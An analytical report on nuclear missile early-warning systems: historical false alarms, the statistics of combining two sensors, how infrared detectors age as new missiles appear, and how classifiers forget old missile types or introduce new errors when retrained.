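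The launches in March 1980 were real. The possible impact points for Soviet submarine missiles fired from near the Kuril Islands included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, when both missiles were found to have landed in Kamchatka, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive.

The June 1980 alarms are less reassuring, although the sensor data were just as clear. A faulty chip put random 2s into the messages that NORAD sent to other command posts. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June. At 2:25 a.m. a Strategic Air Command display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Two minutes later the duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD declared all clear at 2:28 and again assessed the information as false at 2:40, but the Pentagon convened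 a threat assessment conference at 2:49. Strategic Air Command did not end its alert until 2:58.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers made no sense as an attack, and different posts saw different numbers. They explained the late conference by saying the duty officer wanted to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers that too generous. Before the false alarm, the bomber controller was instructed to alert the crews on any indication of attack. Afterwards, the command told him to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first under most conditions. The sensor data had been available all along, but the procedure had not required him to check them.

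All of this evidence concerns false alarms. Officers rejected them largely because working sensors showed nothing, and that reasoning is dangerous if a detector is out of date. Suppose an infrared detector detects 99% of real attacks. A blank display is then about 100 times less likely during an attack than on a quiet day, so it is strong evidence that an alarm from elsewhere is false. If new missiles cut the detection rate to 80%, a blank display is only five times less likely during an attack. An officer who trusted the blank display as much as before could dismiss a correct radar report.

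### Petrov's alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow when a satellite reported a missile launch from Montana and then four more. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said that the system rated the alert's reliability "highest" and that protocol required him to rely on the computer's output. He reported a malfunction instead.

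Petrov said that the radar operators had registered no missiles, but so early in the alert their report was nearly worthless as evidence, even though people often describe the incident as radar overruling a satellite. He made his decision less than five minutes after the alert began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Forden and colleagues write that Soviet-designed satellites would give warning of a US land-based launch tens of minutes before the missiles rose above the radars' horizon. When Petrov decided, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way.

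Petrov had better reasons to doubt the alarm. His briefings had always described a US first strike as massive, but the system reported only five missiles, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He also knew the software well because he spent most of his working time tuning it, and the military had put the system into service before it was fully ready. Even so, he told the BBC that he had thought the odds of a real attack were 50-50. Whether he prevented a war is disputed, because higher command centres still had to assess the alarm, and most accounts agree that the computer had already sent it to the General Staff.

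Petrov had to rely on his own judgement in the minutes before a second sensor could help. He could do so partly because he knew the detector's weaknesses, which is an argument for not changing the detector too often. His judgement also depended on the alarm looking odd. A false report of 300 missiles in a sensible pattern would have been much harder to reject. The program still needed an update, and engineers later rewrote it to filter out such reflections.

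### Two sensors in numbers

The following figures are illustrative, because the real rates are secret. Suppose the infrared system and the radars each falsely report an attack once in five years, and each false report lasts ten minutes, or about 19 millionths of a year. The chance that the other system starts a false report during those ten minutes is 0.2 × 0.000019, or about four in a million. Together the two systems produce 0.4 false reports a year, so false reports from both would overlap about 1.5 times in a million years.

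That result holds only if the two systems fail independently. If one per cent of the false reports have a cause that affects both systems, joint false alarms occur about once in 500 years, more than a thousand times as often. Improving either sensor would barely help. Even if both raised ten times as many independent false reports, those would coincide only about once in 6,600 years, so shared causes would still produce most joint false alarms.

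The chance of missing a launch depends on whether officers require both sensors to agree or accept a report from either one.

| Rule | Launches detected, both sensors at 99% | Launches detected, infrared at 80% and radar at 99% | False reports, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 98% | 79% | 1.5 in a million years |
| Either suffices | 99.99% | 99.8% | One every two and a half years |

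If a report from either sensor is enough to trigger a warning, an outdated infrared detector does little damage, although missed launches still rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. If both sensors must detect the launch, the radars cannot make up for the infrared detector at all, because the chance that both detect a launch cannot exceed the chance that the weaker one does.

The main difficulty with this position is that its supporters want the second sensor both to catch what an old detector misses, which requires the "either" rule, and to stop false alarms, which requires the "both" rule. One pair of sensors cannot follow the two rules at the same step of a decision.

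The US procedure in 1979 and 1980 seems to have used different rules at different steps. A single source was enough to open a conference or start bomber engines, both of which a commander can reverse. Further steps required more evidence, and on 3 October 1979 the duty officer held back for lack of a second radar. This is a sensible compromise. Under it, an old detector would do the least harm at the first step and the most at the last, when the president needs to know how confident NORAD is. The rule NORAD uses today to reach high confidence is not public.

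### What weakens the buffer

The 99.8% figure includes launches that only the radars report, however late the report arrives. By the time radars detect an intercontinental missile, a third or more of the warning time has gone. If commanders need those minutes, a late report counts as a missed detection and the rate falls back towards 80%. Submarine missiles leave even less time. Forden and colleagues estimated that Tridents launched from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radars first detected them.

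Some routes avoid radar altogether. In 2000, Forden and colleagues identified corridors from the Atlantic and the Pacific through which Trident missiles could reach Russian targets undetected. The United States once had gaps too. According to a Carter-era memo published by the National Security Archive, its satellites had blind spots at times, and submarines could fire through them undetected until a new coastal radar began operating.

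Low flight also helps an attacker, because a radar cannot detect objects below the horizon. Based on geometry alone, a radar can detect a warhead 1,000 kilometres up from about 3,700 kilometres away, but a glide vehicle 50 kilometres up from only about 800 kilometres away. At six kilometres a second, the glide vehicle would be overhead in a little over two minutes.

The same new missile may be hard for both sensors to detect, even if they share no equipment. Suppose one launch in ten is of a new type, and each sensor independently misses a tenth of those launches and none of the others. Each detects 99% of all launches. Together they miss one launch in 1,000, rather than the one in 10,000 that multiplying their overall miss rates would give, because all the misses are of the new type.

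A shared intelligence library could have a similar effect. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the satellites' warning process compared each infrared signature with ones previously observed from Soviet missiles. Radar software also needs assumptions about foreign missiles to tell one type from another. If intelligence analysts underestimate a new missile's range, for example, engineers could build the same mistake into both detectors. A radar would probably still notice the object, so the second sensor helps more with detecting a launch than with identifying the missile. There is no public information on how far the US detectors share training or reference data.

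Shared software is the weakness with the clearest history. GAO reported in 1981 that NORAD's 427M computers processed warning data from the whole sensor network. The satellites and coastal radars also sent data directly to the other command posts, which let officers see in 1979 and 1980 that NORAD's output was wrong. But the northern radars, which watched for land-based missiles, sent data only to NORAD, so officers elsewhere had no direct feed from those radars to check a doubtful report against.

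After the second June alarm, NORAD switched to a backup computer that the Pentagon said had completely different hardware and software. Such a backup is a good remedy for common-cause failure, but it is expensive because the military must maintain and recertify two systems. NORAD's next system also had a common-software fault, the one that could discard confirming reports as duplicates.

The AI fusion software that the Defense Innovation Unit is seeking would combine the two feeds and might well detect more than either sensor alone. But crews would lose the ability to check one sensor against the other unless they could still see each sensor's own data. Podvig asks what would have happened in June 1980 if the faulty display had been a situation assessment from a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the system produced the assessment.

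### Whether officials and experts think it is enough

Officials at the time were mostly satisfied. Brown told Carter that the events of November 1979 gave "considerable reassurance", because redundant warning paths had allowed people to correct the computer. After June 1980 he warned that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but argued that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. Hart and Goldwater also expected more false alerts and denied that the country had come close to nuclear war, but they wondered whether controllers could have handled a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first.

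Independent experts have been more sceptical. According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the alarms, argued that they could have ended worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with them or if political tension had been higher. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, thought that plans to launch while under attack had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. In his view, time pressure makes the second sensor less useful even when it works perfectly. Podvig concluded in 2023 that keeping a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", and that the network's design and its operators' assumptions matter more than the technology.

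No official seems to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 whether radar could make up for an outdated infrared detector. The clearest recent evidence is indirect. The Space Force's fiscal 2027 plan is to watch the Arctic with its new infrared constellations instead of polar satellites. More satellites bring some independence, since two that view the same clouds from different positions are unlikely to see the same glint of sunlight, as Forden and colleagues pointed out about the Soviet fleet. The additional satellites would also cover areas that radars cannot reach. But they all measure heat, and the medium-orbit satellites must connect to FORGE. If one outdated detector processed the data from all of them, it could miss a dim missile however many satellites had it in view.

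## How fast a missile detector goes out of date

Long gaps between software releases do little harm if an infrared detector loses little accuracy in the meantime. The loss depends on how often other states field unfamiliar missiles and on which of the detector's three tasks those missiles disrupt: noticing a launch, identifying the missile or predicting the impact point.

### New missiles since late 2016

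Public sources suggest that China, Russia and North Korea first flew or first deployed 12 missiles with ranges above about 5,000 kilometres between October 2016 and October 2026, or one every ten months on average. The Chinese dates come from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The Russian dates come from the same team's *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* and its accompanying table, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The North Korean dates come from *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

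| Year | Missile | State | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Hwasong-14 | North Korea | Liquid-fuelled intercontinental missile |
| 2017 | Hwasong-15 | North Korea | Second liquid-fuelled intercontinental missile |
| 2018 | JL-3 | China | Submarine missile with a range of about 10,000 km |
| 2019 | Avangard | Russia | Glide vehicle on an old SS-19 booster |
| 2020 | DF-41 | China | Mobile missile that can carry up to three warheads |
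| 2021 | Orbital test | China | Glide vehicle that flew around the world first |
| 2022 | Hwasong-17 | North Korea | Larger liquid-fuelled missile |
| 2022 | Sarmat | Russia | Heavy missile for up to ten warheads |
| 2022 | DF-27 | China | Range of 5,000 to 8,000 km, probably with a glide vehicle option |
| 2023 | Hwasong-18 | North Korea | First solid-fuelled intercontinental missile |
| 2024 | DF-31B | China | New version of a solid-fuelled missile |
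| 2024 | Hwasong-19 | North Korea | Longer solid-fuelled missile |

Iran adds nothing to the list because, in the Defense Intelligence Agency's view, it has no deployed intercontinental missiles, though it could have up to 60 by 2035 (Washington Times, 2026).

The table omits missiles that a state has displayed but apparently never flown, since satellites have had no launch to record. The omitted missiles include North Korea's Hwasong-20 and three submarine missiles that, according to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026), have appeared only in parades. China's DF-61, unveiled in 2025, is also omitted because no flight has been made public.

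Some dates are uncertain, but the choice of what counts as new affects the count more. A US intelligence assessment put the first DF-27 deployments in 2022, while a Hong Kong newspaper's Chinese military source said the missile had been in service since 2019. Avangard's booster dates from the Soviet era, China began developing the DF-41 in the late 1990s, and the surveys do not identify the rocket in the 2021 orbital test. Without those three, the count falls to nine, or one every 13 months. Keeping those three and adding three intermediate-range missiles (Hwasong-12, Hwasong-16 and Russia's Oreshnik) and two modified intercontinental ones (China's DF-5C and Russia's Yars-M) raises the count to 17, or one every seven months.

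The next table shows how many new missiles would appear during the gaps between major US software releases at each of these rates.

| Gap between US releases | 9 missiles a decade | 12 a decade | 17 a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 months (FORGE's first two releases) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 33 months (SBIRS Block 10 to Block 20) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 56 months (Block 20 to Baseline Release 23-1) | 4.2 | 5.6 | 7.9 |

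At least eight of the 12 appeared between August 2019, when the Air Force accepted Block 20, and September 2025, when the first squadron accepted FORGE's processing software. Engineers may have added data on some of them to the older system without announcing it.

A missile can also enter service before a software update is approved. 38 North's *Assessing North Korea's Five-Year Effort to Develop 13 New Nuclear and Missile Systems* (2026) dates the Hwasong-18's first flight to April 2023 and its probable deployment to that December, eight months later. Testing and approving Block 20 took almost nine months. At that pace, even an update finished on the day of the first flight would probably have been approved after the missile was deployed. Sarmat has left far more time for an update. It first flew in April 2022, and Kristensen and colleagues judged that Russia had still not deployed any by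 March 2026.

### Names are a poor guide to what a satellite records

A missile with a new name does not always have a new exhaust plume. Kristensen and colleagues think the Chinese DF-31AG is the DF-31A missile on a new launcher. Yars-M will reportedly use the same first stage as Yars, so the two might be hard to tell apart with an infrared sensor early in flight.

A missile's brightness pattern can also change while its name stays the same. North Korea has indicated that an upgraded Hwasong-19 will use the more powerful first-stage motor it showed with the Hwasong-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons At China's 2025 Victory Day Parade* counted nine versions of China's land-based intercontinental missile and judged many of them quite distinct, so the Chinese names, at least, seem to reflect real differences.

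North Korea's Chollima-1 space rocket put a satellite into orbit in November 2023. Its first stage derives from the Hwasong-17 missile, so a detector trained only on the missile might mistake a satellite launch for a missile launch.

An outdated detector would perform worse against some countries than others. Russia has about 532 nuclear-armed missiles on land and in submarines, by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' figures, and only the 12 that carry Avangard belong to a type first deployed after 2014. A large Russian attack today would therefore consist almost entirely of missiles that US satellites have had more than a decade to record. The share of newer missiles will grow if Sarmat replaces the old SS-18 in up to 46 silos. North Korea, by contrast, has perhaps ten intercontinental missiles or fewer, and it first flew every intercontinental type it has tested in 2017 or later.

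### Which changes harm which job

The effects below follow from the physics of each job. They are not test results, which are secret.

| What changes | Noticing the launch | Identifying the type | Predicting the impact point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer exhaust | Worse if the missile was already hard to see | Worse | Slightly worse |
| Shorter burn | Little change | Worse | Worse until the engines stop |
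| Different stages or fuel | Little change | Much worse | Worse until the engines stop |
| Unfamiliar flight path | Little change | Worse | Worse, and much worse for an orbital weapon |
| Warheads or gliders that steer after release | No change | Little change | Much worse |

A shorter burn gives satellites fewer looks at a missile, but it does not necessarily make the launch harder to detect. A missile that must reach the same speed in half the time needs roughly twice the thrust, and its plume will be roughly twice as bright. If the detector combines independent looks so that its score grows in proportion to brightness and to the square root of the number of looks, halving the looks and doubling the brightness multiplies the score by 2 × √0.5, or about 1.4. Cloud reduces the gain. If a missile burns for 180 seconds and clears the cloud after 45, a satellite can watch it for 135 seconds.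 A missile that burns for 90 seconds would clear the cloud after about 32, leaving 58 seconds to watch it, but its score would still be about 30% higher than the first missile's.

But the faster missile is harder to identify because the detector has less than half as much of the brightness curve to match. A change from liquid to solid fuel could make identification even harder. Every intercontinental missile that North Korea flew before April 2023 used liquid fuel, so software that relied on records of those flights had no close match for the solid-fuel Hwasong-18.

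A learned detector's training data may include a missile but not the path it would fly in an attack. According to 38 North, North Korea has never flown an intercontinental missile on its attack path. It launches them steeply upwards instead, so a detector trained on those tests might associate the missile with a climb it would not make in a war. In July 2026 China flew what was probably a JL-2 submarine missile to its full range of more than 7,200 kilometres for the first time, although the Pentagon thinks China has already replaced the JL-2 on its submarines.

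An orbital weapon is also difficult to identify, because its rocket looks much like one carrying a satellite once it has burned long enough to reach orbit. The burn gives no indication of where the payload will come down. A missile needs about 7.2 kilometres a second to travel 10,000 kilometres, while a low orbit requires about 7.8. If the last stage accelerates at 50 metres per second squared, it needs only 12 more seconds of burning to make up the difference. China's 2021 test of such a weapon covered about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes.

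A retrained missile detector still cannot predict which way a hypersonic glide vehicle will turn during its glide or where a missile's separate warheads will head. The glide lasts at least half of the flight, by the definition in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025). Solving both problems requires sensors that can follow the objects after the engines stop.

A warning system can correctly identify a missile without determining whether its warhead is nuclear. Some analysts think crews can swap nuclear and conventional warheads on China's DF-26, which can reach Guam.

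### Does launch detection age more slowly?

Every large rocket produces an enormous plume, so a detector will notice an unfamiliar intercontinental missile if its signal is well above the detection threshold, even if the detector misidentifies it. Supporters of slow updates could use this as an argument.

Suppose that a detector reports anything that scores above 5, and that the scores for each type of missile have a standard deviation of 1. If an intercontinental missile scores 30 on average, a new one half as bright would score 15, and the detector would almost never miss it. The new missile would have to be one-sixth as bright before the detector missed half of its launches. But if a small regional missile scores only 7 on average, a new version that was 30% dimmer would score 4.9, and the detector would miss about 54% of its launches.

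How quickly a launch detector goes out of date depends on how far the brightness of older missiles exceeded its detection threshold. Designers can dim an intercontinental missile only to a limited extent, because accelerating a heavy payload to seven kilometres a second takes a great deal of energy. They can dim shorter-range missiles more. Dim upper stages are also a problem, because a detector might notice the first stage and then lose the missile, which would make its prediction of the impact point less accurate.

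A classifier that must choose a missile's type from a fixed list will misname every launch of a missile that isn't on it. Answering "unknown" avoids the error but gives commanders no information about the missile's range. Each new missile causes this problem from its first flight until somebody adds it to the list. On the main count, type identification would therefore need an update about every ten months, while the detection of large missiles might need one far less often.

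The history of Block 20 only partly supports this. In 2016 DOT&E wrote that the release would suppress clutter to "detect dimmer targets" and automatically point the satellites' staring sensors at a launch to improve tracking and impact prediction. Both improvements relied on satellites that were already in orbit or due to launch, so the Air Force evidently thought that its existing software was leaving some detection ability unused.

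However, the document does not specify which targets were too dim. SBIRS also supports missile defence and gathers information on regional battles, so Block 20 may have been meant to improve detection of short-range missiles. It may also have addressed a weakness that was there from the start, in which case the software had not aged. Block 20 is good evidence that operators wanted better detection of dim targets, but weak evidence that the old detector was getting worse against intercontinental missiles.

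In the same review, DOT&E asked for a "comprehensive threat representation" in Block 20's tests, but the Air Force still could not emulate some emerging threats when it ran those tests in 2019.

### What happens when models meet later data

Machine-learning researchers measure how models age by training them on older data and testing them on newer data. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built *Wild-Time*, a benchmark for this, from five dated datasets that include yearbook portraits, satellite images of land use, hospital records and news headlines. On average, models performed 20% worse on data from later years than on test data from the training period. The researchers tried 13 existing training methods, some designed to cope with changing data, and none closed the gap.

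Detectors of malicious software are a closer comparison because they also face opponents who want to evade them. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) tested three published detectors on about 129,000 Android apps from a three-year period. Earlier studies had reported scores as high as 0.99 out of 1, partly because researchers had mixed the dates, so a detector could learn from apps newer than the ones it was tested on. The detectors did considerably worse when the team trained them only on older apps and tested them on newer ones.

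The size of these declines does not apply to missile warning. Launch detection for large missiles probably goes out of date much more slowly than malware detection, because a new booster takes years to develop and has to obey the same physics as the last one, while a malware author can alter a program in an afternoon and release thousands of variants. Identifying a missile's type is more like malware detection, because failures in both come largely from kinds of object that did not exist at training time.

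If engineers test a missile detector on a random tenth of their recorded launches and train it on the rest, the same types of missile will appear in both sets, and the detector will look better than it would against next year's missiles. Simulated launches cause the same problem if the training and test simulations cover the same missiles. A fairer test would train the detector on missiles that entered service before 2016 and score it only on later ones. Researchers could do this with simulated plumes, without access to secret recordings, though the result would depend on how well they had guessed the newer missiles' brightness.

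Even that test would miss deliberate evasion. Lieutenant General Adams, who directs the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in April 2026 that China and Russia were probably developing ways to defeat the planned US missile defence system. If they also design missiles to exploit weaknesses in the warning software, detection performance will decline faster than it has in the past.

### Scoring every new test launch

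The most direct way to measure ageing is to run the certified detector on every foreign test launch and record how soon after ignition it reported the launch, what missile type it named and with what confidence, and how far its predicted impact point was from the real one. Testers would have to do this before engineers used the launch data for retraining, because a detector's results on data it was trained on don't show how well it handles new launches.

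Flight tests would provide a fair amount of data for retraining. According to the Congressional Research Service, a US official told Congress that North Korea conducted more than a dozen intercontinental missile flight tests between 2022 and 2024, an average of at least four a year. Some missiles would provide little data. Sarmat has had only two known successful flights, in April 2022 and May 2026, and the Hwasong-19 had flown only once by January 2026.

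Even a perfect record over so few launches would reveal little about the true miss rate, so testers should record the detector's score for each launch as well as whether it caught the missile. Suppose that scores for missiles of one type vary with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 5. A single launch that scores 15 is strong evidence that the detector will catch the next one, while a score of 6 is a sign that it could miss a later one. Engineers could agree to start work on an update whenever a new missile scored below a set level or the detector misidentified it.

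Testers could also measure how the performance of past versions changed over time. If the Space Force has kept working copies of Block 10 and Block 20, it could run each version on recordings of every missile that appeared after that version was accepted, then plot the scores by year. The plots would show whether launch detection had declined between releases and whether type identification had declined faster.

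The record would be incomplete. A launch the detector missed would enter it only if another source reported it, such as a radar, a government announcement or advance notice like the one China gave the United States before its DF-31B flight in 2024. Some missiles also become publicly known only when a state uses them, as Oreshnik did when Russia fired it at Ukraine in November 2024.

Much of the necessary work already happens in some form. Operational tests use real launches and replayed recordings, and one of SBIRS's missions is to collect technical intelligence on foreign missiles. There is no public information on whether anyone keeps scoring the certified version after its acceptance tests end.

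## Adding a new missile type without forgetting the old ones

When a state flies a new missile, the part of the detector that identifies missile types needs a new category. The obvious way to add one to a learned detector is to train it further on the few available recordings of the new missile, but this can make it much worse at recognising earlier types, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

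### How a classifier forgets

Suppose a classifier can recognize ten missile types. Its feature extractor condenses a recording into a short list of numbers called features, which might reflect how fast the missile brightened or when it dropped a stage. Its output layer holds a set of weights for each type. The classifier multiplies the features by each set of weights, adds up the results to get a score for each type, and outputs the type with the highest score.

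Suppose recordings of type 4 have the features 1 and 0, and type 4's weights are 6 and 0, so type 4 scores 6 on its own recordings. A new missile has the features 0.8 and 0.6. Type 4 scores 4.8 on it, more than any other type, so the classifier labels it type 4. Engineers add an eleventh set of weights, starting at zero, and train the classifier only on five recordings of the new missile.

Each training step pushes type 11's weights towards the new missile's features. It also pushes every other type's weights away from them, in proportion to the probability that the classifier wrongly gave that type. Nearly all of this reduction falls on type 4. If the other nine types score too low to matter, the scores change as follows:

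| Stage of training | New missile: type 4 score | New missile: type 11 score | Old type 4 missile: type 4 score | Old type 4 missile: type 11 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Partway | 1.8 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Later | 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

Partway through training on type 11 recordings, the classifier identifies both the new type 11 missile and the old type 4 missile correctly, but it gives the new one only a 77% probability of being type 11. Training would normally continue, because more steps raise that probability to over 98%. By then the classifier also labels the type 4 missile as type 11. The engineers would not see this error in the training results, which include no type 4 recordings. A classifier that answered "type 11" every time would score perfectly in training but be right only 9% of the time on equal numbers of all eleven types.

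The classifier is therefore most likely to forget the old types that most resemble the new missile. In a real network, training usually changes the feature extractor too. The features of all ten old types then drift while their output weights still fit the old features, so the classifier can also forget missiles that look nothing like the new one.

### Four ways to limit forgetting

Class-incremental learning is the task of adding categories to a trained classifier. The main families of methods differ in their training objective, the quantity that training minimizes.

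| Family | Training objective | What engineers must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Error on the new recordings and on stored old ones | Some or all of the old recordings |
| Weight penalties | Error on the new recordings, plus a charge for moving weights that mattered before | The old weights and an importance value for each |
| Distillation | Error on the new recordings, plus a charge for departing from the old model's answers | The old model |
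| Frozen extractor | Error on the new recordings, with only the new weights free to move | The old model |

The best-known replay method is *iCaRL* (2016). It stores a limited number of examples of each type, chosen so that their average features stay close to the average for the whole type. It mixes these examples into later training and adds a distillation loss. To classify a recording, it finds the type whose stored examples have the closest average features, as *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) explains. In tests reported in the survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020), accuracy rose in almost all cases as the methods stored more examples per category.

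Elastic weight consolidation is the standard example of a weight penalty. It minimizes the error on the new data plus (λ/2) × the sum, over all weights, of F × (w − w_old)². F estimates how much the old answers depend on a weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight of importance 100 by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving a weight of importance 1 by 1. But the output weights for type 11 were not used in the old answers, so the penalty does nothing to prevent type 11's score from rising on old missiles.

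Learning without Forgetting uses distillation. Engineers first run the new missile's recordings through the old model and save its output probabilities, such as 90% type 4 and 8% type 7. During retraining, the loss includes a penalty that grows as the updated model's probabilities for the ten old types move away from the saved ones. This method needs no old recordings, but it constrains the model's behaviour only on recordings of the new missile.

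Some methods freeze the extractor and train only new output weights or a small added module. Others keep the old extractor and add a complete new one at each update, so the model grows quickly. Many recent methods combine several of these ideas.

### Measuring forgetting

Average accuracy and average forgetting are the usual measures. *Combining Statistical Features and Deep Encodings for Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Time Series Classification* (2026) defines both in terms of a(i, j), the accuracy on the j-th group of categories after the model has learned the i-th group. Average accuracy after T groups is the mean of a(T, 1) to a(T, T). Forgetting for each group except the last is the model's best earlier accuracy on that group minus its final accuracy on it, and average forgetting is the mean of these differences.

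Suppose a classifier correctly names 96% of launches across ten missile types. After engineers add an eleventh, it correctly names 90% of launches of the old types and 80% of the new one. Forgetting, the drop in accuracy on the old types, is six percentage points. Average accuracy is 85% if the ten old types count as one group and the new type as another, or 89% if all eleven types count equally. Some studies also average over the stages of learning, here the 96% before the update and the 89% after it, which gives 93%. A programme office comparing two suppliers' figures would need to know which definition each had used.

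*CIFNet* (2025) used three image collections to compare methods that freeze the extractor with methods that keep training it, and neither kind was best on all three. A method that kept training the extractor had the best average accuracy on one collection, while frozen methods had the best on the other two. Several methods that did well on the first two collections did less well on the third.

### Tests on radar targets

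Radar studies are closer to the warning problem, although their targets are ships and vehicles. *IncSAR* (Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues, 2024) used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military ground vehicles. Its model first learned four types, then the other six one at a time. *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning For Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by allowing only five images of each new type.

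Wang, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *P-SER*, used range profiles, which record how strongly a target reflects radar at each distance along the line of sight. Their simulated data covered seven kinds of ship and three groups of radar reflectors that can look like ships, and their real measurements covered five kinds of ship and one reflector group.

| Study and data | Types at the start, then added one at a time | Training examples per added type | iCaRL's final accuracy | Best rival | Study's own method |
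|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karantaidis and colleagues (2024), vehicles | 4, then 6 | 233 to 299 | 52.7% | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| Karantaidis and colleagues (2025), vehicles | 4, then 6 | 5 | 52.1% | 64.8% | 83.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, simulated ships | 2, then 8 | 3,240 | 43.3% | 77.6% | 81.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, measured ships | 2, then 4 | 4,679 to 12,676 | 53.1% | 75.8% | 76.9% |

The 99.2% result is the least relevant to missile warning. The radar angle differed by only two degrees between the training and test images, and the model had hundreds of examples of each new vehicle. The comparison with iCaRL also seems to overstate the new method's advantage. In the 2024 tests iCaRL was only 71% accurate on the first four vehicles, before it had anything to forget, but in the 2025 tests it began at 99% on four vehicles from the same dataset. This suggests the 2024 set-up suited iCaRL badly.

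A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading. One older method in the 2024 tests lost only four points over the six updates, less than most of the other methods, but it started at 64% and ended at 59%.

With five examples per type, the new method's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 80.2% after the first vehicle was added. In a second test, with the vehicles added in a different order, accuracy rose slightly at that step, from 94.6% to 95.9%. How much a classifier forgets depends heavily on which type comes next, so a test with last year's missile would be a poor guide to the effect of adding next year's.

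Wang and colleagues also varied how many types each update added. On the simulated data, their method ended at 81% after eight updates of one type, 84% after four updates of two and 89% after two updates of four. Every method they tried did worse with smaller, more frequent updates, on both the simulated and the measured data. This is some of the best experimental support for saving changes up into blocks, though it applies to methods that keep few or no old recordings. Retraining on the whole archive each time would largely avoid this loss.

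Wang and colleagues also used physics to estimate each target's size and layout from its echoes, because these change less with viewing angle than the echoes do. This method alone raised average accuracy over all stages from 59% to 80%. Most of the gain came from better recognition at the start, since accuracy still fell by 31 points over the eight updates, compared with 37 without the method. A missile classifier could similarly use burn time and acceleration, which should vary less than brightness with the satellite's view.

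No public study appears to have tested class-incremental learning on infrared recordings of missile launches.

### Why a better classifier can still break old cases

Suppose testers run an old and a new classifier on the same 10,000 recorded cases, and errors fall from 500 to 400, raising accuracy from 95% to 96%. The update may have fixed 300 errors and introduced 200 new ones, which are called negative flips. The negative flip rate would then be 2%, even though average accuracy improved and the forgetting measure could be zero.

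An official approving the update needs to know which missile types the flips affect. If the 10,000 cases contain 1,000 of each of ten types and all 200 flips affect one type, the classifier has lost the ability to recognise a fifth of that type's cases. Calling an intercontinental missile a regional one is also a worse mistake than confusing one intercontinental type with another.

Researchers often adjust the flip rate for accuracy. If the two versions made unrelated errors, the new version's 4% error rate would apply equally to the 9,500 cases that the old one got right, producing 380 flips. The actual 200 flips are 53% of that. Testers can use this relative rate to compare updates to models of different accuracy, although the number and kind of actual errors are what matter in service.

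Flips occur even when engineers change almost nothing. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If about half of those disagreements favoured the old model, replacing it with the new one would introduce errors on about 5% of images without improving overall accuracy. Starting from the old model's weights did not prevent flips either. Commercial firms also have a version of the frozen baseline. The team, at Amazon, said companies seldom update trained models, despite constant improvements in research, because of the risk of such errors.

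*MUSCLE* (2024), a study of updates to language models, found more negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) when the new model was only slightly more accurate than the old one. If missile classifiers behave the same way, frequent retraining for small gains would produce many flips for little benefit.

### What it costs to reduce flips

Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation, which penalizes the new model for departing from the old one's output. The penalty is six times as heavy on training examples that the old model got right, so training favors copying the old model's successes over copying its mistakes.

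*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) covers updates that add categories. New categories crowd the old ones, so correct answers in the old categories win by smaller margins. The team added a bonus to the new categories' scores during training and removed it afterwards, which left the old categories with wider margins. The updated model also learned from the old model and a separately trained new one.

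Each table cell gives the result without the method, then with it. Ricci and colleagues reported errors on old categories and on all categories, and the figures for new categories are calculated from those.

| Update | Negative flips | Error on old categories | Error on new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues: retrain on the same 1,000 categories | 6.4%, then 2.4% | 30.3%, then 30.5% | – |
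| Yan and colleagues: go from 500 to 1,000 categories | 8.1%, then 7.1% | 23.7%, then 24.1% | Not reported |
| Ricci and colleagues: go from 500 to 1,000 categories | 9.2%, then 6.1% | 28.4%, then 24.7% | 37.4%, then 40.8% |
| Ricci and colleagues: go from 50 to 100 categories, changing only the output layer | 7.1%, then 3.3% | 19.4%, then 15.2% | 19.8%, then 23.9% |

Focal distillation works well for routine retraining, reducing flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) with almost no loss of accuracy. It helps much less when the list of categories grows, as it would when a new missile is added. Ricci and colleagues' method removes more of these flips and leaves overall error about the same, but errors on the new categories rise by three to four points. In missile warning, those would be errors on the missile that prompted the update.

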